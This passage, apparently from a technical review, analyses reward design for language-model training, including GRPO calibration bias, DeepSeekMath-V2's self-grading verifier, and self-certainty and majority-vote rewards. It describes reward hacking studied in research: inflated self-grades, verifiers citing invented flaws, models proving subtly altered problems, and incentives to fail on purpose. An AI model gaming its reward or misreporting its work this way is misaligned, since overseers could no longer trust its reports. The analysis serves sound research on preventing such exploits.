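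The same problem affects a model's confidence in its own answer when all the attempts in a group give the same answer, since they are then all right or all wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation also reflects the difference in reward between them, and the distortion is harder to predict. Tan and colleagues trained with their confidence rewards without dividing by the standard deviation.

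### The effective target

Ye and colleagues work out which forecast the rescaled reward favours. For each possible outcome, take the probability the model's evidence supports and divide it by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event with belief p, and spreads σ₁ if it happens and σ₀ if it does not, the effective target is

(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

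The result holds for large groups, and ε adds slightly to each spread. With a belief of 0.7 and spreads of 0.1 and 0.3, the two terms are 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.3 = 1, so the target is 7/(7 + 1) = 0.875, whereas it would be 0.7 only if the spreads were equal.

The spreads differ because a proper rule passes the slope test, meaning that a small change in the stated confidence c changes the reward in proportion to 1 − c if the event happens and to c if it does not. When a model's forecasts cluster tightly around c, the ratio of the spreads, σ₀/σ₁, is therefore about c/(1 − c). The target's odds are then roughly the odds of the belief multiplied by the odds of the current forecast.

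At a belief of 70%, honest forecasts give target odds of 7/3 × 7/3, or about 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target is about 93%, and after that about 97%. For beliefs below 50%, the target moves towards 0 in the same way. At exactly 50%, the target equals the model's current forecast, so training doesn't correct an exaggerated one.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this feedback loop by calculating GRPO's average advantages for three sets of forecasts. When the forecasts covered the whole scale evenly, the division did almost no harm. When they clustered around the true probability, it favoured overconfident ones, and the bias grew as the forecasts became more extreme. The pattern was similar for the logarithmic and Brier scores.

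### Calibration with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect in training, using the logarithmic score as the reward. They compared GRPO with two algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction.

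The first task used 10,000 synthetic yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each category with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model, with no text or reasoning, learned to state a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. Under GRPO, it ended up stating 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below.

For the second task, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on data from a large gene experiment. The model had to output the probability that turning down one gene would strongly affect the activity of a given set of other genes. The test used genes whose effects the model hadn't seen in training.

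| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic task | Accuracy, synthetic task | ECE, gene task | Accuracy, gene task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%. With the division, the forecasts also separated positive cases from negative ones slightly less well, scoring 0.69 on the gene task compared with 0.72 without it.

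In the gene comparison, Bereket and Leskovec took GRPO's model from the point in training where the other three methods had their best validation rewards. GRPO's validation reward had started to fall much earlier, so stopping it sooner would probably have narrowed the gap.

### Forecasts with several outcomes

Ye and colleagues found the same effect in a much larger model on real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, to search dated news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. Most of the questions had more than two possible outcomes. They trained one pair of models with the Brier score and another with the logarithmic score, and the models in each pair differed only in the division.

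They then tested the models on 3,188 forecasts. The Brier loss in the table runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Reward in training | Loss with division | Loss without | Unusable forecasts with division | Unusable forecasts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

Before training, the model had a loss of 0.731 on this benchmark. Giving every option the same probability yields a loss of 0.771. Training with the division therefore made the model worse, to about the level of uniform guessing.

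The pair trained with the logarithmic score is the cleaner comparison because its gap depends less on unusable forecasts, which get the maximum loss of 2. Without those forecasts, the gap remains about 0.09 for the logarithmic pair but falls from 0.09 to about 0.04 for the Brier pair. Ye and colleagues also compared only cases in which both models gave usable forecasts, and the improvement from removing the division was still statistically significant. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

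In these runs, the division made the forecasts too extreme, but in theory it can distort them in other ways. Suppose the evidence supports probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for three outcomes, and the reward spreads are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The effective target is then about 29%, 53% and 18%, which gives the second outcome the highest probability. Ye and colleagues prove that the target becomes more extreme when the more probable outcomes have smaller spreads. Without that ordering, it can also become flatter or shift probability between outcomes.

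### Contests that reward only the winner

When a group has two answers, GRPO's division gives the better-scoring answer +1 and the other −1, however small the difference. This makes the reward a contest, which encourages exaggeration. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, a 2007 paper by Lichtendahl and Winkler, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their actual beliefs.

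Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a rival reports 90%. If the first forecaster reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. Reporting anything above 90% raises their estimated chance of winning to 80%, because they then win whenever the event happens.

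Real contestants do this. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on the data science site Kaggle, modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Choosing the forecaster with the highest total score is still the most popular way to pick a winner, according to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024).

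Research on these contests also distinguished subtraction from division years before GRPO existed. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), Kilgour and Gerchak give each forecaster their own score minus the average of the others' scores. RLOO uses the same subtraction, and honesty remains the best choice under it. Witkowski and colleagues turn these differences into chances of winning a single prize, which also rewards honesty.

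They show that dividing each score by the total doesn't make honest reporting the best strategy. In their example, a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and faces a rival who reports 100%. Reporting 50% gives the forecaster a 71% chance of winning the lottery, while reporting 80% gives a 74% chance. In another example, the contest multiplies a forecaster's score by 0.6 on average if the event happens and by 0.448 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the event has an 80% chance then does best by reporting 84.3%, which matches the effective target formula.

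### When the reward depends on the other answers

The subtraction is safe only if an answer cannot affect the other answers' rewards. Some newer formulas break this condition, for example by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. Developers use such bonuses to stop a model from giving the same response every time.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that the subtraction then changes what the model learns. An answer that raises the other answers' rewards also raises the average that GRPO subtracts from that answer's reward, so GRPO penalizes this effect. In a group of K answers, the average update weights an answer's effect on the others' rewards by −1/(K − 1). Maximizing the group's total reward would require a weight of +1.

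With two answers in a group, both get the same bonus for being different, so GRPO removes it completely when it subtracts the group's average reward. GRPO keeps a third of the bonus's proper weight with four answers and three sevenths with eight, and the share is always less than half, however large the group.

This can make a model overstate how much people agree. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. Its reward was twice the share of people who chose that answer, minus the share of the model's other sampled answers that matched it. This formula is sound because the average reward is highest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the population's.

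GRPO nevertheless trains the model towards a more one-sided distribution. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three options, Gao and colleagues' theory predicts these results:

| Group size | Distribution under GRPO |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 4 | 95%, 5%, 0% |
| 8 | 85%, 15%, 0% |
| Very large | 80%, 20%, 0% |

Training with two answers per question raised the squared error between the model's answers and the survey from 0.20 to 0.49. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference (0.51). Larger groups helped only partly, since the error was still 0.18 with four or eight answers.

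Gao and colleagues' alternative, Team-GRPO, gives each answer credit in proportion to how much the group's average reward would change without it. This lowered the error to 0.08 with two answers. For a simple bonus that is the same for both answers in a pair, a developer can instead keep GRPO and increase the bonus, tripling it for groups of four, but no increase works for groups of two. An increase also can't fully correct the formula in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), which multiplies an answer's quality by its distance from the others.

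### Testing the quantity the optimizer uses

Developers should therefore test the advantages that reach the optimizer, the part of the algorithm that updates the model, as well as the formula. A short simulation can do this:

```
# p = belief, G = group size
# reports = how often the model states each confidence
repeat many times:
    outcome = 1 with probability p, otherwise 0
    group = G confidences drawn from reports
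    rewards = full reward of each answer, with all added terms
    advantages = (rewards - mean(rewards)) / (std(rewards) + epsilon)
    add each advantage to the running average for its confidence
print the confidence with the highest average advantage
```

A group of reports spread evenly over the whole scale can hide the problem. With the Brier score, a belief of 70%, and reports spread evenly from 65% to 75%, the simulation should print 70% without the division and 75% with it.

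The division can also magnify small flaws. A bonus of 0.001 for sounding certain is negligible in the raw formula. But if four answers tie on everything else and two of them earn the bonus, those two get advantages of +1 and the other two get −1, the same as if two answers were right and two were wrong. Length penalties have the same problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that an added length term keeps affecting the update even when the main reward barely separates the answers.

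Some developers normalize each part of the reward separately before adding the parts together. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves that this divides each part's weight by that part's spread, so training no longer uses the weights in the written formula. If correctness rewards have a spread of 0.5 and Brier penalties have a spread of 0.1, the penalty counts five times as much relative to correctness as the formula specifies. RLCR passes the best-effort test with a penalty weight of 1, but with a weight of 5, a deliberate error earns more than the model's best answer whenever that answer has less than an 80% chance of being right.

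Ye and colleagues point out that a format penalty doesn't change which behaviour is best, provided the model can follow the format, but it also affects the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. If one answer in a group of 16 loses a point for bad formatting, the standard deviation is at least 0.24. If the other rewards have a standard deviation of 0.04, their differences then count about a sixth as much as they would without the penalty.

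Clipping, which GRPO and PPO usually use to limit how much one batch of answers can change the model's probabilities, seems less harmful. Bereket and Leskovec found that even a very tight limit left calibration almost unchanged in the synthetic task. Gao and colleagues prove that the limit does not change where training can settle, although in their simulations, reusing the same batch many times moved the results slightly towards the favoured answers.

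The simulation treats the model's current reports as fixed, but they change throughout training, so developers can also track the average reward on held-out questions before any normalization. In Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment, this average started falling early in the GRPO run, while accuracy would have been almost no use as a warning.

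## A model that grades its own proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to check against an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one language model, the generator, to write proofs and another, the verifier, to grade them. The generator also grades its own proofs, and it gets a higher reward if its grade is close to the verifier's. This reward favours admitting a flaw over hiding it, but only if the verifier is likely to find the flaw.

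### Inflated self-grades

The verifier scores a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error. When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The generator could improve a proof once the verifier pointed out its problems, but it didn't judge its own work as strictly as the verifier did. The paper doesn't report how often the generator wrongly called a proof correct.

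Other researchers have measured similar inflation. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents built on three leading models succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks, and all systematically overestimated their chances. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. Late in a task, they overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points.

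Like scoring with an answer key alone, rewarding only the verifier's grade would do nothing to correct the inflation.

### The formula

The generator writes a proof, an analysis of the proof and a self-grade s′. The verifier gives the proof a grade s and the analysis a quality score m, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = F × [0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m]

F is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise. So about three quarters of the reward depends on the proof. The rest is 1 minus the gap between the two grades, multiplied by the quality of the analysis. With the right format and full marks for the analysis, the possible rewards are:

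| Self-grade | Verifier gives 0 | Verifier gives 0.5 | Verifier gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

No self-grade dominates another. Claiming perfection earns the most if the verifier agrees and nothing if the verifier finds a fatal error.

### What a perfect self-grade means

The formula penalizes the absolute gap between the grades, so the self-grade it elicits is the median of the model's distribution over possible grades, rather than a confidence. The linear rule also elicits the median for right-or-wrong answers.

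Suppose a model believes the verifier will give its proof a 1 with probability 51% and a 0 with probability 49%. Before the 0.24 weight is applied, claiming a 1 earns 0.51 on average, claiming 0.5 earns 0.50 and claiming a 0 earns 0.49. The model does best by claiming a 1, just as it would if it were 99% sure, so someone who reads the grade can't tell whether the model was 51% or 99% sure.

The generator's instructions set a stricter standard than the formula. They allow a self-grade of 1 only if the model finds no problem in its proof. But under the formula, if the model finds a doubtful step in a proof that will probably pass anyway, it earns more on average by claiming a 1.

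Squaring the gap would not fix this on a three-point scale. In the example, the model's expected grade is 0.51, so its best claim would be 0.5, which is supposed to mean "minor errors". A designer who wants to know the model's confidence could instead ask for the probability of each grade and apply a proper scoring rule to all three.

The middle grade is also hard to assign. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) points out that a grader who can't solve a problem may notice a gap in a proof without knowing how serious it is or whether it can be fixed. Such a grader can say the proof is incomplete but has little basis for choosing between 0 and 0.5.

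### Failing on purpose

The generator chooses the proof that it grades, so the formula also has to meet the best-effort condition. To simplify, suppose the only grades are 0 and 1 and the analysis always gets full marks. If the proof has a probability p of passing, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

0.76p + 0.24 × max(p, 1 − p)

At p = 40%, the best self-grade is 0, and the expected reward is 0.304 + 0.144 = 0.448. A deliberately broken proof with a self-grade of 0 earns 0.24. If the two weights were swapped, the honest attempt would earn 0.096 + 0.456 = 0.552, less than the 0.76 for the broken proof.

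| Chance of passing | Honest attempt, actual weights | Broken proof, actual weights | Honest attempt, swapped weights | Broken proof, swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.292 | 0.24 | 0.708 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 0.448 | 0.24 | 0.552 | 0.76 |
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.24 | 0.600 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.24 | 0.800 | 0.76 |

With the swapped weights, sabotage has a higher expected reward than best effort whenever the chance of passing is below 76%. In this simplified case, the formula meets the best-effort condition as long as the proof's weight is at least as large as the self-grade's, and the actual weights satisfy this by a wide margin.

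### A reward for invented flaws

Shao and colleagues found a loophole in the reward they first used to train the verifier. Mathematicians had graded a set of proofs, and the verifier earned 1 minus the difference between its grade and theirs, provided it used the right format. The content of its written analysis didn't affect the reward. If a proof deserved a 0 because one step divided by zero, the verifier could give it a 0, cite a nonexistent error elsewhere, and still earn the full reward.

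To close the loophole, the researchers had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained to raise this same score, some of the gain may come from it learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly, whether or not they are better.

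The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that finds no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious errors, so an analysis loses marks for inventing a flaw but never for missing one. In the verifier's training, the mathematicians' grades compensate for this, because a verifier that misses a serious flaw will usually give the wrong grade. The generator's reward includes no human grade, so a flaw the generator misses lowers its reward only if the verifier detects it.

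This makes reporting an error riskier than reporting a perfect proof. If the only grades are 0 and 1, a self-grade of 1 earns p on average before the weight of 0.24, and a self-grade of 0 earns (1 − p)m. If the model can describe its errors perfectly (m = 1), a self-grade of 1 earns more only when p is above 1/2. If it detects that something is wrong but can't identify the error, and its analyses score 0.5 on average (m = 0.5), a self-grade of 1 earns more whenever p is above 1/3.

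The quality score also restores some of the incentive to fail on purpose, because a planted error is easy for the model to describe. Suppose the model's analyses score an average of 0.5 for honest failures and 1 for planted errors. On a problem with a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt earns at most 0.184 on average, while a planted error earns 0.24. Sabotage earns more than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below about 19%, although partial credit for honest attempts would narrow that range. Shao and colleagues don't report any sabotage.

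Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a verifier using a meta-verifier that compares each analysis with a mathematician's list of the proof's errors, so missing a flaw also lowers the score. This requires much more human work, and they collected about 2,000 expert annotations.

### Agreement with the verifier

The generator's self-grade reward depends on matching the verifier's grade, whether or not the verifier is right. Suppose the generator's information shows that its proof has a fatal flaw. If the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof a 1, a self-grade of 1 earns 1.00 and an honest 0 earns 0.76. If the verifier catches the flaw and gives the proof a 0, a self-grade of 1 earns 0 and an honest 0 earns 0.24. So even with a perfect analysis, the honest grade has the higher expected reward only if the verifier catches such flaws more than half the time.

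Not all strong models reach that level on difficult proofs. Kong and colleagues asked eleven models to judge 888 proofs that mathematicians had also checked. The best model rejected 73.8% of the invalid proofs, but Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9%. When a rejection also had to identify the right flaws, the rates fell by 12.3 percentage points on average. The researchers chose proofs that were plausible and hard to judge, so a verifier should catch more errors in ordinary ones.

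Graders may also be most lenient on weak proofs, where the generator most needs correction. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested a model that graded without supporting material. On proofs that human experts had scored 0 to 2 out of 7, the model's grades were an average of 1.7 points too high. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that judges' preference for proofs from their own model family was small compared with their general grade inflation, so a verifier from another company could be just as lenient.

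Training can make the problem worse by steering a model towards the verifier's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and compared the training verifier's scores with those of a stronger panel of judges. With a weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less. With a stronger verifier, the reward and the panel's scores stayed close, although the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. In proof writing, *QED* (2026) describes models that subtly changed the problem, for example by strengthening an assumption, and gave a plausible proof of the altered statement.

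Checking a proof several times catches more flaws. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. If each check caught a flaw 40% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the eight would catch it 98% of the time. But checks by the same model probably miss some of the same flaws, so the real gain is smaller. Each extra check also adds another chance of rejecting a valid proof.

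Blind spots are a particular concern in DeepSeekMath-V2 because each round of generator training started from the verifier's parameters. In the last two rounds, the team replaced human graders with an automatic procedure that labels a proof perfect if repeated checks find no genuine flaw. If every check misses a flaw, the proof enters the next verifier's training data labelled perfect. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figures.

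Their test of the trained generator's self-grades has the same limitation. For each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, they ran 32 attempts and picked the proof with the highest self-grade. The verifier scored the selected proofs well above the average attempt, so the test shows that the self-grades agree with the verifier, which is what the formula rewards.

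The contest results are better evidence, because mathematicians checked the proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. On problems it did not fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. These results came from a large search, with 64 initial proofs per problem and up to 16 rounds of revision. The paper doesn't report how often proofs that the model graded as perfect were flawed.

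### Averaging the target

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* tries to improve the absolute-error reward by changing what the model has to match. The model answers a math problem eight times and states a confidence c each time. The confidence reward is

−|c − (λ × group accuracy + (1 − λ) × own correctness)|

Group accuracy is the share of the eight answers that are right, and own correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The main version uses λ = 0.5. Training applies this reward only to the words that state the confidence and applies a separate correctness reward to the rest, so a deliberate error earns nothing extra.

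Tan and colleagues note that this reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Averaging repairs only part of the fault. Suppose the model knows how often it solves a question but can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The best confidence to report is then the median of the target:

| True success rate | Own correctness only (λ = 0) | Equal mix (λ = 0.5) | Group accuracy only (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
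| 60% | 100% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 100% | 81% | 75% |
| 90% | 100% | 94% | 87.5% |

When the target is group accuracy alone, the remaining error comes from the small group size. In a very large group, the share of right answers would be almost exactly the success rate, and the best report would match it. A larger group doesn't fix the equal mix, because half of the target still comes from a value that is either 0 or 1. With a very large group and a success rate of 70%, the best report under the equal mix would be 85%. The paper's proof that confidence will match the success rate assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward used in training.

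The measured results do not follow this order, probably because of the table's assumption. Across five sets of math problems, the ECE was 0.138 with own correctness only, 0.128 with the equal mix and 0.209 with group accuracy only. After working through a problem, a model often has some idea whether that attempt succeeded, but group accuracy gives right and wrong attempts the same target. Own correctness rewards telling them apart, and a model that is nearly certain an attempt is right or wrong loses little accuracy by rounding its confidence to 100% or 0.

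RLCR, which is strictly proper, had an ECE of 0.139 in the same comparison, so properness alone didn't decide the outcome. Separating the two rewards had a larger effect. Without the separation, the equal mix had an ECE of 0.258, and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%.

DeepSeek's formula could use averaging too. If the generator had to match the average of many verifier grades and could state any number from 0 to 1, random variation between checks would no longer push its self-grade to an extreme. Averaging would not remove errors the verifier makes consistently.

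### Later rewards for self-assessment

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the imperfect verifier by using math problems with known answers. The model sees a problem and one of its own earlier solutions, and earns a reward for correctly judging whether the solution is right. Since the solution is fixed, the reward can't reinforce deliberate errors in it. Each training batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model gains nothing by approving everything.

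Their results suggest that learning to solve problems doesn't reliably teach a model to judge solutions. A 3-billion-parameter model judged 59.8% of another model's solutions correctly before training, 55.2% after training to solve problems and 65.7% after training to judge. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.5%, 68.8% and 69.5%. Training only to judge improved problem solving about as much as training to solve did.

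In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs. Test cases determine which programs are correct. They warn that the model may start writing empty or trivially wrong programs because these are easy to score correctly. To prevent this, they train the scoring only on pairs with at least one correct program.

Singh and colleagues' scoring reward is 1 minus the gap between the model's score and the truth, but drops to 0 if the gap exceeds 0.2. If a program has a 70% chance of being right, the model earns an average of 0.70 for scoring it 1, 0.56 for scoring it 0.8 and nothing for an honest 0.7. They added the cut-off because without it the model learned to give every program a score near 0.5. Without the cut-off, the reward favours extreme scores unless the model has no idea whether a program is right. The scores near 0.5 therefore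 suggest that the model couldn't yet tell good programs from bad ones, or that something else in training favoured such scores.

A model that searches for information and revises its answers could also earn more reward by making an error on purpose and then fixing it. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) removes this incentive by giving a correct final answer the same assessment reward whether it replaced a wrong answer or was right all along. A deliberate error therefore earns no extra reward, and the model might fail to correct it.

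*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trains a model to predict an outside judge's scores, on several qualities, for its answers to open-ended questions, which have no answer key. The paper describes this as distilling the judge into the model, which is also an accurate description of DeepSeek's self-grade reward. Using an outside judge limits how much the model can overrate its own answers. When the reward is the model's own verdict, the model can increase it by approving everything, which *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls "always-yes collapse".

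## Rewarding agreement or self-confidence when there is no answer key

When developers have no answer key or reliable verifier, they sometimes compute the reward from the model's own outputs, such as a grade it gives itself, its certainty about each word, or the agreement among its answers. These rewards don't depend on whether the answer is right, and training on them often raises accuracy at first and then lowers it. DeepSeekMath-V2 also has the generator grade itself, but compares those grades with a separate verifier's.

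### Self-grades with no outside check

Suppose a model grades its own answer from 0 to 1 and the grade is the reward. A grade of 1 gives a reward of 1 and a grade of 0.3 gives a reward of 0.3, whether the answer is right or wrong. Since a grade of 1 always gives the highest reward, training pushes the model to choose it every time.

The incentive is weaker if training reinforces only the solution, because the model can then raise its reward only by writing solutions that its own check accepts. The result depends on how hard the check is to fool. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried self-checking on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target and checking a solution takes only arithmetic. Around step 200, the model's verdicts became less accurate, which the researchers attribute to the model exploiting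 its own check. The verdicts then recovered and stayed right more than half the time, while the share of solved puzzles kept rising. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions, but a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

### Rewarding certainty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes. The self-certainty reward measures how far these probabilities are from an even spread, averaged over the response. Another common reward is negative entropy, which is Σ q ln q over the token probabilities q. A model split evenly between two tokens gets a reward of −0.69. If it becomes more certain and puts 90% on one token and 10% on the other, the reward rises to −0.33, even if the favoured token is wrong.

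In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models with GRPO on 7,500 math problems, rewarding self-certainty instead of checking answers against a key. The table shows the models' accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

| Model | Before training | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
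| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |

Only the model with extra mathematical pretraining kept improving. Qwen2.5-3B's early gain came from formatting. Before training, it got 291 problems right, but 31 of those answers were in the wrong format and didn't count. At step 20, it got 289 right, and only one was in the wrong format. By step 40, the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, which is the number of wrong answers in its own breakdown.)

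The models' responses also showed less doubt. Zhang and colleagues counted fourteen words that often mark hesitation or a turn in the reasoning, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". By step 80, these words appeared about a third less often in Qwen3-1.7B's responses and less than half as often in Qwen2.5-3B's. On one algebra problem, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it reached its length limit. After 40 steps with an entropy reward, it answered correctly and stopped. After 80 steps, it added the terms wrongly, didn't check, and answered −5x + 3.

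The damage may not show up on a single test. With the entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 over 80 steps, but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on harder contest problems.

Some certainty formulas also have loopholes that can be found with simple arithmetic. If the reward is the probability of the whole response and each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token response gets a reward of 0.35 and a hundred-token response gets 0.00003, so the formula favours short responses. Rewarding low average entropy per token removes this bias, but a model can then lower the average by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. In training, He and colleagues observed both problems.

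When He and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reward in their comparison, self-certainty was among the slowest to deteriorate. But Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that self-certainty collapsed in every setting they tried. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces the raw certainty score with votes based on comparisons between responses and reports better results, though the votes still come only from the model.

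### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Under majority reward, the model answers a question several times, and each final answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model makes three attempts, each with a 60% chance of answering A and a 40% chance of answering B. An answer of A matches the majority unless both other attempts give B, so it earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 on average. An answer of B earns 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 on average. Training therefore makes A more likely, whichever answer is right. He et al. prove that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1 if that answer remains the majority and each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

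A model can also earn the highest possible reward, 1, by ignoring the question and always answering "0", because every attempt then matches the majority. Answering "0" isn't a dominant strategy, since a single attempt gains nothing by switching to "0" while the others give "7". But training can move all the attempts to "0" together because they come from the same model.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, identified this fixed answer as a best policy and then observed something close to it in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, with 32 answers per problem. Accuracy on held-out contest problems peaked at about double its original level in all three cases, and for two of the sets it matched the accuracy from training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it reached 75% of the level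 eventually achieved by training with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the majority reward jumped. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

Careful tuning delays the collapse but doesn't seem to prevent it. He et al. combined the most stable settings they could find, and a model trained on DAPO still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The results also depend on the starting model. In tests by Rahman et al., majority reward helped only a math-specialized model, while Qwen2.5-3B improved briefly on science questions and collapsed after 500 steps. A Llama model improved under majority reward only if it had first learned from written-out reasoning.

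### Why accuracy rises before it falls

The arithmetic for a single question predicts only that a model becomes surer of the answer it already favours. He and colleagues confirmed this by using a certainty reward to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. Improvement on new problems must therefore come from effects that carry over between questions.

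*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured these effects in five models. When an update changed a model's output on a question, less than 1% of the change came from that question's own answers, and the rest came from other questions in the batch. Wrong majority answers pushed the model in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while right ones pushed it in a shared direction. In one training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made a right answer more likely on an estimated 82% of them. Randomly reversing up to 30% of correct labels left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length changed it.

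Errors stop cancelling out when many questions push the model towards the same wrong habit. He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. With 32 problems, accuracy on other tests improved even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why more problems can make training less stable. Some parameters affect only one problem, while others affect all of them, such as a general preference for a particular number. In a training set of N problems, each problem supplies about 1/N of the signal, so its own answer settles more slowly as N grows. A shared preference receives the signal from every problem and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N, so it has more time to take over when there are more problems.

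Ding's model has two possible answers and three attempts per problem. In this setup, a shared preference can grow while the answers to a typical problem are split more evenly than about 79 to 21. Halving the strength of the shared connection roughly quadruples the number of problems the model can train on before collapsing. In a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

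Shafayat and colleagues also prevented collapse by taking the majority answers from the untrained model and keeping them fixed. These answers then serve as an answer key with errors, so "0" earns no reward unless it was the original majority answer. The results were comparable to those from updating the majority answers during training. Other remedies were stopping training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, and training on only the easiest third of problems.

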